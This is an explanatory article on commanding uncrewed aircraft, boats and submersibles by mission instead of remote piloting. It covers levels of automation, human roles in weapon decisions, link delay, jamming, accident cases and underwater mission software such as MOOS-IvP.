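# Commanding autonomous vehicles by mission instead of piloting them remotely

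## What a human controls when nobody is on board

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with nobody on board. People direct these vehicles in two broad ways. In remote piloting, a person watches a camera picture and steers the vehicle in real time over a data link. In mission-level command, a person tells the vehicle what to do, where, for how long and within what limits, and the vehicle steers itself. Underwater vehicles without a cable have worked by mission for decades because radio barely penetrates seawater. Armed forces are now moving some of their aircraft and drones towards mission-level command, which raises the question of what a person still controls when no longer steering.

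To describe how a vehicle is controlled, it is more useful to say which parts of the control a person does and which parts the machine does than to call the vehicle a "drone" or "autonomous". Both words are used for vehicles piloted remotely and for vehicles commanded by mission. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), for example, counts as autonomous both a guided bomb that follows a script after release and an aircraft whose operators interpret its sensor data and make its decisions over a link.

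### Loops inside loops

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring what the vehicle is doing, comparing that with what it should be doing, and correcting the difference. Engineers usually picture a vehicle's control as several such loops, one inside another. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) draw three for an uncrewed aircraft. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable in the air. The next, the navigation loop, gets it to its waypoints, brings it over a target on time and keeps it out of no-fly zones. The outermost manages the mission and the payload (the cameras, other sensors or weapons on board), and it requires someone to watch what the sensors pick up and decide what it means for the job. A further loop, which people attend to only now and then, checks that the aircraft's systems are running within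 normal limits.

If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. A stalled aircraft can't follow a route or send back useful pictures. The innermost loop therefore needs attention first, and a person who has to close it by hand has little attention left for the others. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, an American drone with a crew of two on the ground, as examples of what happens when operators get these priorities wrong.

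*System Description and Design Architecture for Multiple Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (Albus, 1988) describes a six-level control system for two small submersibles. Each level breaks the command it receives into smaller commands for the level below. An order to clear mines from a channel enters at the top. It becomes tasks for a group of vehicles, then a job for one vehicle on one object, then a series of short movements, then a smooth path through the water, and finally power to particular thrusters. A person could in principle intervene at any level.

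| Level | What the vehicle works out | What a person entering here would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Which groups of vehicles pursue which objectives, and in what order | New objectives, strategy or priorities |
| Group | Which vehicle does which task | Tactics, and tasks for individual vehicles |
| Vehicle task | A sequence of movements around one object | An object and a job, such as a mine to defuse |
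| Elementary move | A path clear of obstacles | A named manoeuvre, such as an approach to part of a target |
| Primitive | Smooth speeds and accelerations | Points on a local map |
| Servo | Thruster direction and power | Joystick or steering-wheel movements |

The mission level makes a new plan at least every 30 minutes, and each plan runs to the end of the mission, which may be hours away. The interval is about five minutes at the group level, one minute for a single vehicle's task, and ten seconds for an elementary move. Below that, the cycles take fractions of a second. In a later, related design for ground vehicles, the lowest level sends new output to the actuators every 5 milliseconds. Albus's figures describe a design more than a working fleet. The project's sponsors, including the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, ended it for lack of money in December 1987. By then the team had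 tested only the three lowest levels on real vehicles, in Lake Winnipesaukee in New Hampshire, and had not built most of the interfaces for people.

Remote piloting puts a person in the innermost control loop. The pilot sees the aircraft drift, moves the stick and watches for the result, and every correction has to cross the data link. The pilot has only the remaining attention for the route and the mission. Under mission-level command, the vehicle stabilises and navigates itself, and people work on the outermost loop, at intervals of minutes or hours. *Control Technologies*, a National Academies chapter on uncrewed aircraft, describes much the same division, in which stability and flight management typically run on board while mission management happens wholly or partly elsewhere.

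In practice, the line between piloting and commanding is blurrier than the definitions suggest, because hardly anyone controls every part of a vehicle directly. In Albus's scheme, a person using the joystick commands the motion of the whole submersible, and the servos turn that into thrust from each motor. Cummings and colleagues put every uncrewed aircraft that the US Department of Defense had in 2007, including the Predator, at some level of supervisory control. A rough test is what happens when the person lets go of the controls for a minute. The person was commanding the vehicle if it continues its task, and piloting it if it drifts or starts an emergency routine.

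### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Supervisory control is the human's job once the machine runs its own control loops. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, compares it to a boss directing a human subordinate. The supervisor gives a computer goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The computer reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data if the supervisor asks for it. The machine carries out the task using those instructions and its own sensing. The supervisor steps in intermittently, whereas a pilot has to attend all the time, and many machines can be supervised from one station. Supervisory control doesn't require distance, so a person can supervise a machine in the same room.

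That covers a lot of ground, from approving every step to looking in once a day. To grade the possibilities, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up ten levels of automation. Their study dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles and the manipulators on them, though people now apply the scale to almost any machine. In the condensed form that most later writers use, the levels run roughly like this:

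1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports if the human asks.
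9. The computer acts, and reports if it judges a report necessary.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal, because the system no longer needs a human's approval before it acts and will proceed unless a human vetoes the action.

A single level of automation doesn't show which functions a vehicle has taken over, which is usually what one wants to know. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the title of the original three-page table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". A vehicle on a mission takes thousands of such steps. It may hold its depth at level 10, change its route at level 7 and wait for approval at level 5 before it cuts a cable. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

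Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. At level 3, the computer only presents options, but it may already have settled the outcome if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn what they were. Someone who approves a target from a machine's shortlist is in this position. The meaning of "fully autonomous" also depends on how the task is defined. The cars in DARPA's Urban Challenge, a competition for self-driving vehicles, had to navigate a set course without help, but none of them could have carried out an errand such as buying groceries.

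Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly fixed the problem by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Johnson and colleagues think this still neglects how much the human's work and the machine's depend on each other. They are probably right, but separate grades are a clear improvement for the narrower purpose of describing who does what.

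The National Research Council likewise concluded that no single number can fully describe a vehicle's autonomy. The problem is visible in one of the military scales it collected, a four-level scale for the X-45, an experimental combat drone that Boeing built for DARPA and the US Air Force. At the scale's lowest level, "manual operation", a human directs every mission function, but the vehicle still flies itself.

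### Who steers, and who picks the target

Who steers an armed drone and who selects and engages its target are separate questions, though arguments about armed drones often confuse them. Selecting and engaging a target means deciding what to attack and applying force to it. Either a person or a machine can perform each function, so there are four combinations. The X-45's scale separates the two functions, and "manual" on that scale does not refer to flying.

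When a pilot flies an armed Predator by hand and the crew choose the target and fire the missile, people control both the steering and the attack. Under manual operation, the X-45 steers itself and people decide on the attack. This was the pattern expected for advanced vehicles in 2005, when the National Research Council listed authorising weapons among the jobs that humans would still do even in highly autonomous systems.

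A wire-guided torpedo comes close to being a weapon that a person steers but that locks on by itself. A submarine's crew steer it through a wire that unreels behind it, until the torpedo's own sonar finds something to home on. Although the crew mean to hit a particular ship, the sonar determines which echo the torpedo follows.

Cummings and colleagues discuss a demonstration with wide-area search munitions, which are small flying weapons that search an area for targets. The demonstration assumed that the munitions would detect targets and decide among themselves which should attack, while a person supplied only high-level goals. These abilities were not yet operational in 2007. A narrower version did exist in Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1990s that circles an area and dives on radars whose emissions it detects.

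A vehicle can steer itself without being allowed to choose targets. A survey submersible, for example, can steer itself for a week without making any decision about force. In practice, though, the two functions affect each other. One reason to let a vehicle steer itself is that the data link may fail, and without a link it cannot receive permission to fire. Whoever sends it out then has to choose the target before launch, rule out firing while the link is down, or let the vehicle choose the target.

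### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers usually describe a human's part in such decisions by its relation to "the loop". A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop can veto an action that will otherwise go ahead. A human out of the loop can do neither once the vehicle is under way. The first arrangement is also called management by consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale), and the second management by exception (level 6).

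Saying that a person is in, on or out of the loop is nearly useless without naming the function. During a single flight, one person can easily be out of the loop for stabilisation, on the loop for navigation and in the loop for a weapon. Bamberger (2006), describing research at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, writes of taking the human out of the loop in the control of individual vehicles, while an operator still supplies the goals, constraints and resources.

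Stating which function a human supervises still describes only the formal arrangement. The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, was working under management by exception during the 2003 invasion of Iraq when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its operators were on the loop for the decision to fire. By Cummings and colleagues' account, they had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training in a highly complex system. They did not use the veto. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it. That may be right, but an operator without this bias might also fail to catch an error in 15 seconds with a faulty display.

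The X-45's scale had a similar problem. At its management-by-exception level, the system acts automatically when there is too little time for an operator to intervene, and the operator may cancel or redirect actions within defined time limits. The designers therefore assumed that the supervisor would be too slow for the fastest actions, yet the level is still labeled as having a supervisor on the loop.

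When a crew drops a guided bomb on coordinates they have checked, they are out of the loop as soon as it leaves the aircraft. But they decided what it would hit and when, and they knew what was there. They seem to have had at least as much control over the attack as the Patriot's operators had over theirs. This is one reason many states demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard whose content they still dispute, rather than just a human somewhere in the loop.

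## Remote piloting and the link it depends on

Every step along a remote pilot's data link adds delay. Schroer (2016), in *Autonomous Warplanes*, follows one movement of the stick from a Predator's ground station to the aircraft. The station turns the stick's position into numbers, and computers and routers pass these along a fibre-optic cable to a satellite terminal. The terminal sends them by radio to the satellite, which relays them to the aircraft. The aircraft's electronics decode them and drive a small motor on a control surface. The pilot sees the effect only after video and instrument readings have travelled the same route in reverse. Schroer, who flew Predators for the US Air National Guard, says the whole delay is several seconds. The trade publication SatNews (2009) gives 2 seconds.

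Remote piloting needs a short delay, a link that can carry video, a signal that doesn't drop out, and a crew at the controls whenever the vehicle is moving. A vehicle that steers itself can go without any of these for a while.

Pictures take up most of the link's capacity. In 2005, the National Research Council put the command data for uncrewed aircraft at a few hundred kilobits per second. The standard link for sending sensor data down ran at 10.7, 137 or 274 megabits per second, up to about a thousand times as much. Satellite capacity is expensive, so crews ration it. The Predator has a fixed camera in its nose and better ones in a turret underneath. According to Schroer, crews generally leave the nose camera off in flight to save capacity for the turret. They then can't see what is ahead of the aircraft, and the Air Force has lost more than one Predator to weather the crew couldn't see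 and avoid. The shortage of satellite capacity also limits how many aircraft a force can fly in one region at once.

### Ten seconds of delay under water

The delay is much worse under water, where signals have to travel as sound. *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* (Verplank, 1978) gives the example of a submersible without a cable, about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) from its operator. Sound takes 1 second (T) to travel between them. The sound link carries 10 kilobits per second and one coarse picture takes up 80 kilobits, so each picture takes 8 seconds (S) to send.

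A picture is complete on the operator's screen T + S after the camera takes it. The operator's response then needs another T to reach the vehicle. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the total is:

delay = 2T + S = 2 × 1 + 8 = 10 seconds

At 1.5 metres per second, or about 3 knots, the vehicle covers 15 metres in that time. The picture also stays on the screen for 8 seconds until the next one replaces it. If the operator sends a command just before the picture changes, the picture is 18 seconds old (2T + 2S) when the command reaches the vehicle, and the vehicle has moved 27 metres.

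Verplank's remedy was a predictor display. A computer next to the operator runs a simple model of how the vehicle responds to commands. It draws a symbol on the old picture to show where the latest commands will have taken the vehicle. The symbol moves as soon as the joystick does, so the operator steers the symbol and the real vehicle follows some seconds later.

To try this out, Verplank programmed a simulation with randomly generated terrain, drawn in perspective and updated every 8 seconds. The course was two straight ridges. Pushing the joystick forward set the speed, and pushing it sideways set the rate of turn. The simulated vehicle automatically kept its height above the ground, and there were no currents. The display also marked where the next picture would come from, because operators had found the sudden changes of view very confusing.

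| Display | Course covered | Time | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor, very low speed | One ridge (half the course) | About 5 minutes | 40 |
| Predictor, picture every 8 seconds | Whole course | 3 minutes | 23 |
| Predictor, picture only on request | Whole course | About 3 minutes | A third to a half as many |

Without the predictor, operators could keep track of the ridge only by going extremely slowly. At that pace, the whole course would have taken about 10 minutes and 80 pictures, more than three times as many as with the predictor.

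Sending pictures on request produced an unexpected saving. When pictures came on a fixed schedule, an operator would make a short move and look for the result in the next picture. But the camera had taken that picture before the command arrived, so the move appeared only in the following one. When operators had to ask for each picture, they tended to "move and wait". They drove a stretch at higher speed, stopped, asked for a picture and waited 10 seconds for it. Verplank recommended offering both modes, with pictures on request for precise positioning in calm conditions and regular pictures for continuous travel.

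Verplank called the results "at best preliminary". They come from typical runs with a single set of delays and no currents. An unmodelled current of a quarter of a metre per second would put the symbol 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres off after 18. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the experiment, though. Better compression and faster acoustic modems can shorten S, but T depends on the speed of sound in water, which engineers can't change.

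### The same arithmetic for an aircraft

An aircraft's radio link could send Verplank's 80-kilobit picture in less than a hundredth of a second, even at 10.7 megabits per second. Radio also travels far faster than sound, but a signal still needs roughly a quarter of a second to go up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and down to an aircraft. The formula then gives about half a second. Schroer attributes most of the delay to processing along the way, which would explain why crews wait 2 seconds or more.

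Aircraft move much faster than submersibles, though. At 50 metres per second (about 97 knots), an aircraft travels 100 metres during a 2-second delay. That hardly matters at an altitude of 5,000 metres with nothing nearby. But on a standard three-degree approach to a runway, the aircraft also sinks by about 5 metres in those 2 seconds, and a wing tipped by a gust can level again before the pilot's correction arrives. The late correction can then make the next swing worse.

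The U.S. Air Force dealt with the satellite delay by splitting each flight between two crews, which it calls remote split operations. One crew near the runway takes off and lands over a direct radio link, and another, usually in the United States, flies the rest by satellite. This avoids the delay during takeoff and landing, when it is most dangerous, but the crews have to hand the aircraft over in flight.

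In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Williams (2006) found mishaps connected with such handovers in almost every uncrewed aircraft system. In one, a crew sent a command to stop the engine of a damaged Shadow, a small Army surveillance aircraft, while it was on the ground. The aircraft didn't receive the command because its antenna was broken. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, and the command, still waiting in the software, stopped that aircraft's engine. These accidents commonly involved people taking over without knowing how the controls or the software were set.

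A newer version of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, needs no pilot near the runway. According to AIN's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery* (2018), crews controlled the MQ-9A Reaper by hand for take-off and landing, while its manufacturer, General Atomics, designed the newer MQ-9B from the outset to do both automatically. In a December 2017 demonstration, a crew in California used a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B at an airfield in Arizona, about 300 miles away, and start six automatic take-offs and landings. In *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B*, General Atomics promises that this will reduce the crew and equipment needed at the runway. The satellite delay remained, but it no longer mattered much for landing because the aircraft corrected its own path down to the runway.

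No arrangement of crews would overcome the signal delay between Earth and Mars. According to Schroer, a signal's round trip takes between 8 minutes and more than 40, depending on where the planets are, so NASA's rovers have to do much of their own steering.

### Predator and Global Hawk

The US Air Force has used both approaches at the same time, on different aircraft. A pilot flies the Predator from a ground station while a sensor operator works its cameras and lasers. The Global Hawk, a much larger surveillance aircraft that flies far higher, followed a plan from the start. Before the flight, people prepare its route and the places it should photograph. The National Research Council reports that one keystroke is then enough for it to taxi out, take off, carry out the mission, return and land. The "pilot" mainly exchanges messages with air traffic control and watches the status data.

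Calling the Predator "hand-flown" simplifies slightly. The National Research Council says it can fly automatically between planned waypoints, though a person handles takeoff and landing, aims the cameras and points the laser at a target. Schroer writes that it has essentially no autonomous capability beyond a limited ability to follow a programmed route home when it loses contact. These can both be right, because Schroer counts a machine as autonomous only if it assesses its surroundings and makes decisions, which following waypoints doesn't require.

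Keeping a remotely piloted aircraft in the air takes many people. SatNews counted a three-person team in the United States for each aircraft on patrol, plus the landing crew abroad. If each team works eight hours, one round-the-clock patrol needs nine people a day, and the 50 simultaneous patrols that the Air Force wanted by the start of 2011 would need 450. These figures exclude the landing crews, mechanics and video analysts.

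Global Hawk's control station was also staffed. Plans from the 1990s called for a mission commander and for workstations to plan missions, monitor the aircraft, check image quality and manage communications. But one operator was meant to monitor up to three aircraft, which nobody could do while flying one by hand.

An aircraft that nobody is flying by hand can still crash because of human error. Williams describes a Global Hawk that landed at an alternate airport after a temperature problem in its electronics. To handle descents, its mission-planning software entered a speed of 155 knots between any two successive waypoints that differed in height by more than a set amount. Nobody had expected this rule to apply on the ground, but two waypoints on the taxi route differed by enough. When the crew, unaware of the error in the plan, told the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots,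 failed to make a turn, ran off the runway and collapsed its nose gear. Someone taxiing by hand would hardly have chosen that speed.

Hand-flying has its own typical accidents. The best comparison is between two Army aircraft in an earlier FAA study, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004). A pilot standing beside the runway with a radio-control box took off and landed the Hunter. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right on the box were reversed. The Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically. Human factors played a part in 15 of 32 Hunter accidents (47%) and 5 of 24 Shadow accidents (21%). Almost half of those 15 Hunter accidents involved difficulty landing, and another fifth involved pilot errors during take-off. These pilots could see their aircraft directly and had no satellite delay, so a faster link would not have helped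 them.

The figures are shares of accidents, so they don't show that the Shadow crashed less often per hour of flight. Its automatic landing system also sometimes failed and caused accidents. The comparison does suggest that automatic take-off and landing removes a particular kind of human error.

Figures for the Reaper are harder to use as evidence about remote piloting because they lack flight hours and a full breakdown of causes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that accidents destroyed nearly 4.6 Reapers a year between fiscal 2015 and 2021. The military news site Task & Purpose counted 12 lost outside combat in accident reports going back to 2021, some through mechanical failure and some through pilots' mistakes. A Predator group commander whom Schroer quotes said in 2012 that human factors caused a higher percentage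 of major mishaps in Predators than in crewed aircraft. The commander blamed the controls, which engineers had built for a technology demonstration and never had time to design properly. Better controls would presumably have prevented some of those accidents with pilots still flying remotely.

### Jamming, and what a cable solves

A jammer transmits on the frequencies of a data link so strongly that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. A remote pilot needs the downlink to receive the picture and the uplink to send commands, so jamming either one prevents remote piloting.

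Jamming can make remote piloting harder well before it breaks the link. If interference cuts the link's capacity to a tenth, each picture takes ten times as long to send, unless the system makes the pictures coarser. This increases S in Verplank's formula, and the pilot of a fast drone then faces the kind of delay that made the submersible so hard to steer.

A jammer often has the advantage of being closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open space, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer with the same power and a similar antenna, the jammer's signal reaches it 100 times as strong as the pilot's. An attack drone flies away from its pilot and towards the people who want to jam it, so the link tends to be worst near the target. An antenna that points up at a satellite picks up less interference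 from the ground. But Schroer points out that the satellite system depends on a few ground terminals, and that an attack on one of them could cut off every remotely piloted aircraft in a theatre of war. A thunderstorm over a terminal can cause some of the same disruption.

When a remotely piloted vehicle loses its link, it can only follow the lost-link instructions it already carries. A Predator flies a programmed route home, so the aircraft may well survive, but its task stops. Rebecca Grant noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2014 that Reapers over Afghanistan had worked in relatively permissive conditions, where their operators could keep in almost constant contact. Grant expected disrupted satellite links to be a main reason for giving aircraft more autonomy. A vehicle that steers itself can continue its task when the data link fails, but it still needs to know where it is, and an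 enemy can jam satellite navigation too.

Another solution is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable from a spool as it flies, and commands and pictures travel through it as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect the connection, and the drone doesn't reveal its position by transmitting. The cable can easily carry sharp video, and light travels 20 kilometres through it in about a tenth of a millisecond. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used small attack drones controlled this way.

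The drawbacks are mostly physical. The drone can't fly further than its cable, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to a battery or payload. The cable can snag on trees and buildings or break, and an enemy may follow it back to the pilot. It also doesn't reduce staffing, since someone has to fly each drone all the way to the end. Some other drones finish the attack by themselves, so they don't need a link over the last, most heavily jammed stretch.

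### What a person at the controls still does better

A person who is steering can react to things that nobody planned for. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of remotely operated ground robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider remote operation critical in unknown and complex terrain where full autonomy is impractical. The operator and the robot may judge the same slope differently, because the robot has sensors on the spot, while the operator has late and incomplete pictures but more knowledge and experience. An operator may refuse a route that the robot rates as passable, or overrule its warning.

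A person can take over only if the controls allow it. Helios, an experimental solar-powered aircraft, broke apart in turbulence in 2003. According to the accident report that Williams cites, the pilot's panel offered only autopilot-type settings, with no direct control of attitude and no way to recognise that the aircraft was about to go out of control. Direct control might not have saved Helios, because the turbulence was beyond what the aircraft could withstand.

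*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what is gained and lost by commanding a robot instead of piloting it in routine work. In the experiment, 16 people each used two modes to pick up simulated Moon rocks with a robotic arm in virtual reality. In one mode, they moved the arm with a joystick throughout. In the other, they looked at a rock or a place to put it and confirmed with a button, and the arm did the rest. They placed rocks either anywhere on a platform 30 centimetres wide or in a particular 10-centimetre square, and in some trials they also had to respond to spoken alerts.

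Supervision took 18.4 seconds per rock, compared with 47.7 with the joystick. Grasping accounted for nearly three quarters of the difference. Participants also rated the workload of supervision lower, at 18.3 compared with 32.5 on a 100-point scale. Emergency alerts slowed them by about 20% with the joystick and 7% while supervising when they could put the rocks anywhere on the platform.

Participants placed rocks in the small square more accurately with the joystick than under supervision. They missed the centre by an average of 2.4 centimetres with the joystick and 4.1 under supervision, and got 135 of 144 rocks into the square, against 126. With the joystick they could watch the rock come down and adjust until they let go, while under supervision they couldn't correct the arm once they had confirmed the spot.

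Some of this result depends on the set-up. The simulator gave the arm each rock's exact position, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras, so supervision may look faster than it would be on the Moon. Thirteen of the 16 participants had little or no experience with joysticks, and experts would probably have narrowed the time gap. The loss of precision may come partly from choosing a spot by eye, and a more exact way of pointing might recover that part. He and colleagues suggest letting the arm do the routine movements and handing the final placement back to the person.

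Their set-up has no link delay, and the joystick's advantage depends on seeing and correcting each small movement at once. An astronaut working beside the arm could do that. For an operator on Earth, the radio signal alone would take about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so placing a rock by hand would probably mean moving a little and waiting, as in Verplank's simulation.

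## How underwater vehicles came to be commanded by mission

Radio signals reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth could steer a robot there, though slowly. In the sea, radio signals fade almost at once. Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives small currents in the water and loses its energy to them, and higher frequencies lose it faster. Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs* gives the underwater range of a Wi-Fi signal as about 10 centimetres. (An AUV, or autonomous underwater vehicle, is an uncrewed submersible that works without a cable.) GPS uses frequencies not far below those of Wi-Fi, so a submerged vehicle can't receive it either. Navies send short texts to submarines by radio at very low frequencies, but this takes huge transmitters on shore, and the submarine can't reply the same way.

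Light carries somewhat farther than radio in clear water, but Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, puts the practical range of both at tens of metres. Beyond that, a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound.

### What sound can carry

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in the sea, more than four times its speed in air, but radio is about 200,000 times faster than sound in the sea. In Verplank's example, the sound's travel time made up 2 of the 10 seconds of delay.

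The data rate is usually the tighter limit. Hydro International reports that systems working over tens of kilometres typically carry a few hundred bits per second. Schneider, who took part in at least fifteen sea trials, got between 20 and 2,000 bits per second in good conditions from a widely used short-range modem. Verplank's 80-kilobit picture would take 40 seconds to send at 2,000 bits per second and more than an hour at 20.

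These rates also vary a lot from place to place. Near the Italian island of Pianosa, in water 100 metres deep, the modem's fastest setting worked at up to 1.6 kilometres. In about 20 metres of water off Panama City, Florida, the link failed for tens of minutes at a time, especially beyond several hundred metres. Sound reflects off the surface and the seabed, and in shallow water the echoes overlap the original signal and garble it.

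The season also affects how far sound carries, because sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. *Adaptable Underwater Networks* (2020), a study by the UK's defence laboratory and partners, simulated links at a spot in the North Sea in January and July. In July the warm surface layer bent the sound down into the seabed and limited the range to between 1 and 1.8 kilometres. In January most of the simulated links reached further.

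Communicating by sound is even harder when the vehicle is moving, because its motion shifts the pitch of the signal and its propellers add noise. In *Acoustic Based Tactical Control of Underwater Vehicles*, Marr (2003) tried to redirect a moving vehicle called ARIES by sound in very shallow water. Until then, engineers had relied mostly on tests between fixed modems. Marr found that a reliable link needed shorter ranges than those tests had suggested.

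Even where the link works, a crew may prefer not to use it, because anyone in range with an underwater microphone can hear a sound pulse. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, separates whether communication is possible from whether it is desirable. A silent vehicle is harder to find, and an enemy has fewer chances to jam it or take it over. But its owners can't check on it, locate it or change its orders. A vehicle hunting submarines has an especially strong reason to keep quiet, since its target is listening.

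### From cables to stored tasks

The older solution was the remotely operated vehicle, or ROV. A cable supplies its power and carries commands and video, so a pilot on the ship can steer it in real time. ROVs are still common, but the ship has to stay nearby, and cables become unwieldy in deep water. Hydro International mentions a towed system that needed 8,000 metres of cable to search for the missing airliner MH370.

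In the late 1970s, Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory at MIT was looking for a middle ground between remote piloting and full autonomy. Many undersea jobs varied too much for fixed automation, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do them unaided. The group therefore proposed that a human do the planning and make the judgements, while a computer carried out short stretches of the work.

T. L. Brooks, a student there, built a system called SUPERMAN to do this with a mechanical arm. The operator could move a "master" arm by hand while the working arm copied it, and could feel the forces on the working arm through the master. The operator could also store a series of movements as a program, recording each position by moving the arm there and pressing a button. Other buttons added commands such as "grasp", and a dial set the amount of force.

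Brooks's example was taking a nut off a bolt. The stored program, saved as "NUT-OFF", runs like this:

1. Move to the nut and grip it with a set force.
2. Turn the hand by 180 degrees and stop.
3. Pull a short distance in the direction that would take the nut off.
4. If the force against the pull is above 100 (in the system's own units), the nut is still on the bolt. Move back, let go and start again from step 1.
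5. If the force is lower, the nut is off, and the program ends.

The force test replaces the operator's watching, so nobody has to know in advance how many turns the nut needs. The program also works on nuts in other places, because one command makes all its positions relative to where the arm is when the program starts. The operator only has to bring the hand to the next nut. A companion program, "NUT-IN-BOX", uses fixed positions because the box doesn't move. The operator could join the two programs and run them with a single button, and could take over at any time by pulling on the master arm.

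A stored program suits a slow link, but this one has a weakness in step 4. If the jaws slip off the nut, the pull meets no resistance, and the program ends just as if the nut had come free. Someone watching would see the mistake immediately, but a person who commands by stored task has to think of such cases beforehand or find out about them later.

SUPERMAN was a laboratory arm that would have worked over a cable. Vehicles without a cable needed stored tasks for everything, including steering. By the late 1990s, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts had a small survey vehicle called REMUS that could follow a programmed route. Von Alt and Stokey, in *Naval Special Warfare Support with REMUS*, proposed launching such vehicles from inflatable boats to survey water 3 to 6 metres deep before a landing. According to Schneider, missions in 2013 were still mostly preprogrammed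 surveys, with at most some simple redirection along the way.

### A mission as a short file

A survey plan is mostly a list of places to go, with a speed and a depth, plus rules for when to start and stop. In *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors*, Benjamin (2026) teaches this to MIT students with a one-page training mission. The mission runs on MOOS-IvP, free software for marine vehicles that Paul Newman began in 2001 and Benjamin extended in 2004. MOOS passes messages between the programs on a vehicle, including the IvP Helm, which determines where the vehicle should go.

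The training mission has two parts, which the software calls behaviours. Two switches, DEPLOY and RETURN, determine which one is active.

| | Survey | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Active when | DEPLOY is on and RETURN is off | DEPLOY and RETURN are both on |
| Route | Five corners of an area about 120 metres across | One point near the start |
| Speed | 4 metres per second | 2 metres per second |
| A point counts as reached | Within 5 metres | Within 2 metres |
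| On finishing | Turns RETURN on | Turns DEPLOY off |

Both switches are off at first, so the vehicle does nothing. The operator's only task is to turn DEPLOY on, which starts the survey. The vehicle then steers itself along the route. When it finishes, the survey behaviour turns RETURN on, which makes the survey inactive and starts the trip home. At the end the vehicle turns DEPLOY off and stops.

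On real missions, vehicles must also stay within limits. *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) describes a behaviour that checks whether the vehicle has left its permitted area, gone too deep, come too close to the seabed or run out of time. Another behaviour brings the vehicle to the surface at intervals. A standby copy of the helm can take over if the main one crashes or freezes.

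### Two computers in one hull

On many research vehicles, the helm runs on a separate computer from the manufacturer's own, an arrangement engineers call the "backseat driver" design. The autonomy computer in the back seat supplies a heading, a speed and a depth, and the manufacturer's computer in the front seat controls the fins and propeller to achieve them.

Eickstedt and Sideleau's *The Backseat Control Architecture for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* describes how this worked on the US Navy's Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.65 metres long that two people can carry. The two computers exchanged short text messages over a serial cable, typically once a second. The front seat sent the compass heading, position, battery charge and water measurements, and the back seat replied with the next course, speed and depth. One exchange per second was enough because the vehicle, at its top speed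 of 4 knots, covers only about 2 metres in that time.

The reason for the split was partly commercial. Manufacturers kept their control software secret, and their main customers, such as oilfield surveyors, were happy with a fixed route. Researchers wanted vehicles that could change course in response to what they measured, and they didn't want to rewrite their software for every model. Eickstedt and Sideleau report that the two-computer design also worked on three other types of vehicle, with changes only to the program that translates between the two computers.

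The design also clearly separates mission-level command from low-level control. People send all their orders to the back seat, and an order can't be more detailed than a heading, speed and depth unless the front seat accepts other commands.

### How the helm picks a heading

Several behaviours are often active at once, and they may call for different headings. One simple rule is to obey only the most important behaviour. Another is to average the headings, but this can be dangerous. If one behaviour calls for passing a rock on the left and another on the right, the average heading points straight at the rock.

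In the IvP Helm, each behaviour instead scores every possible combination of heading, speed and depth. The helm multiplies each behaviour's scores by a weight, adds them up for each combination and picks the one with the highest total. It repeats this one to four times a second. Schneider compares it to two people choosing a film. If each names only a favourite, one of them loses out, but if each ranks the whole list, they can often find a film a little further down that suits both.

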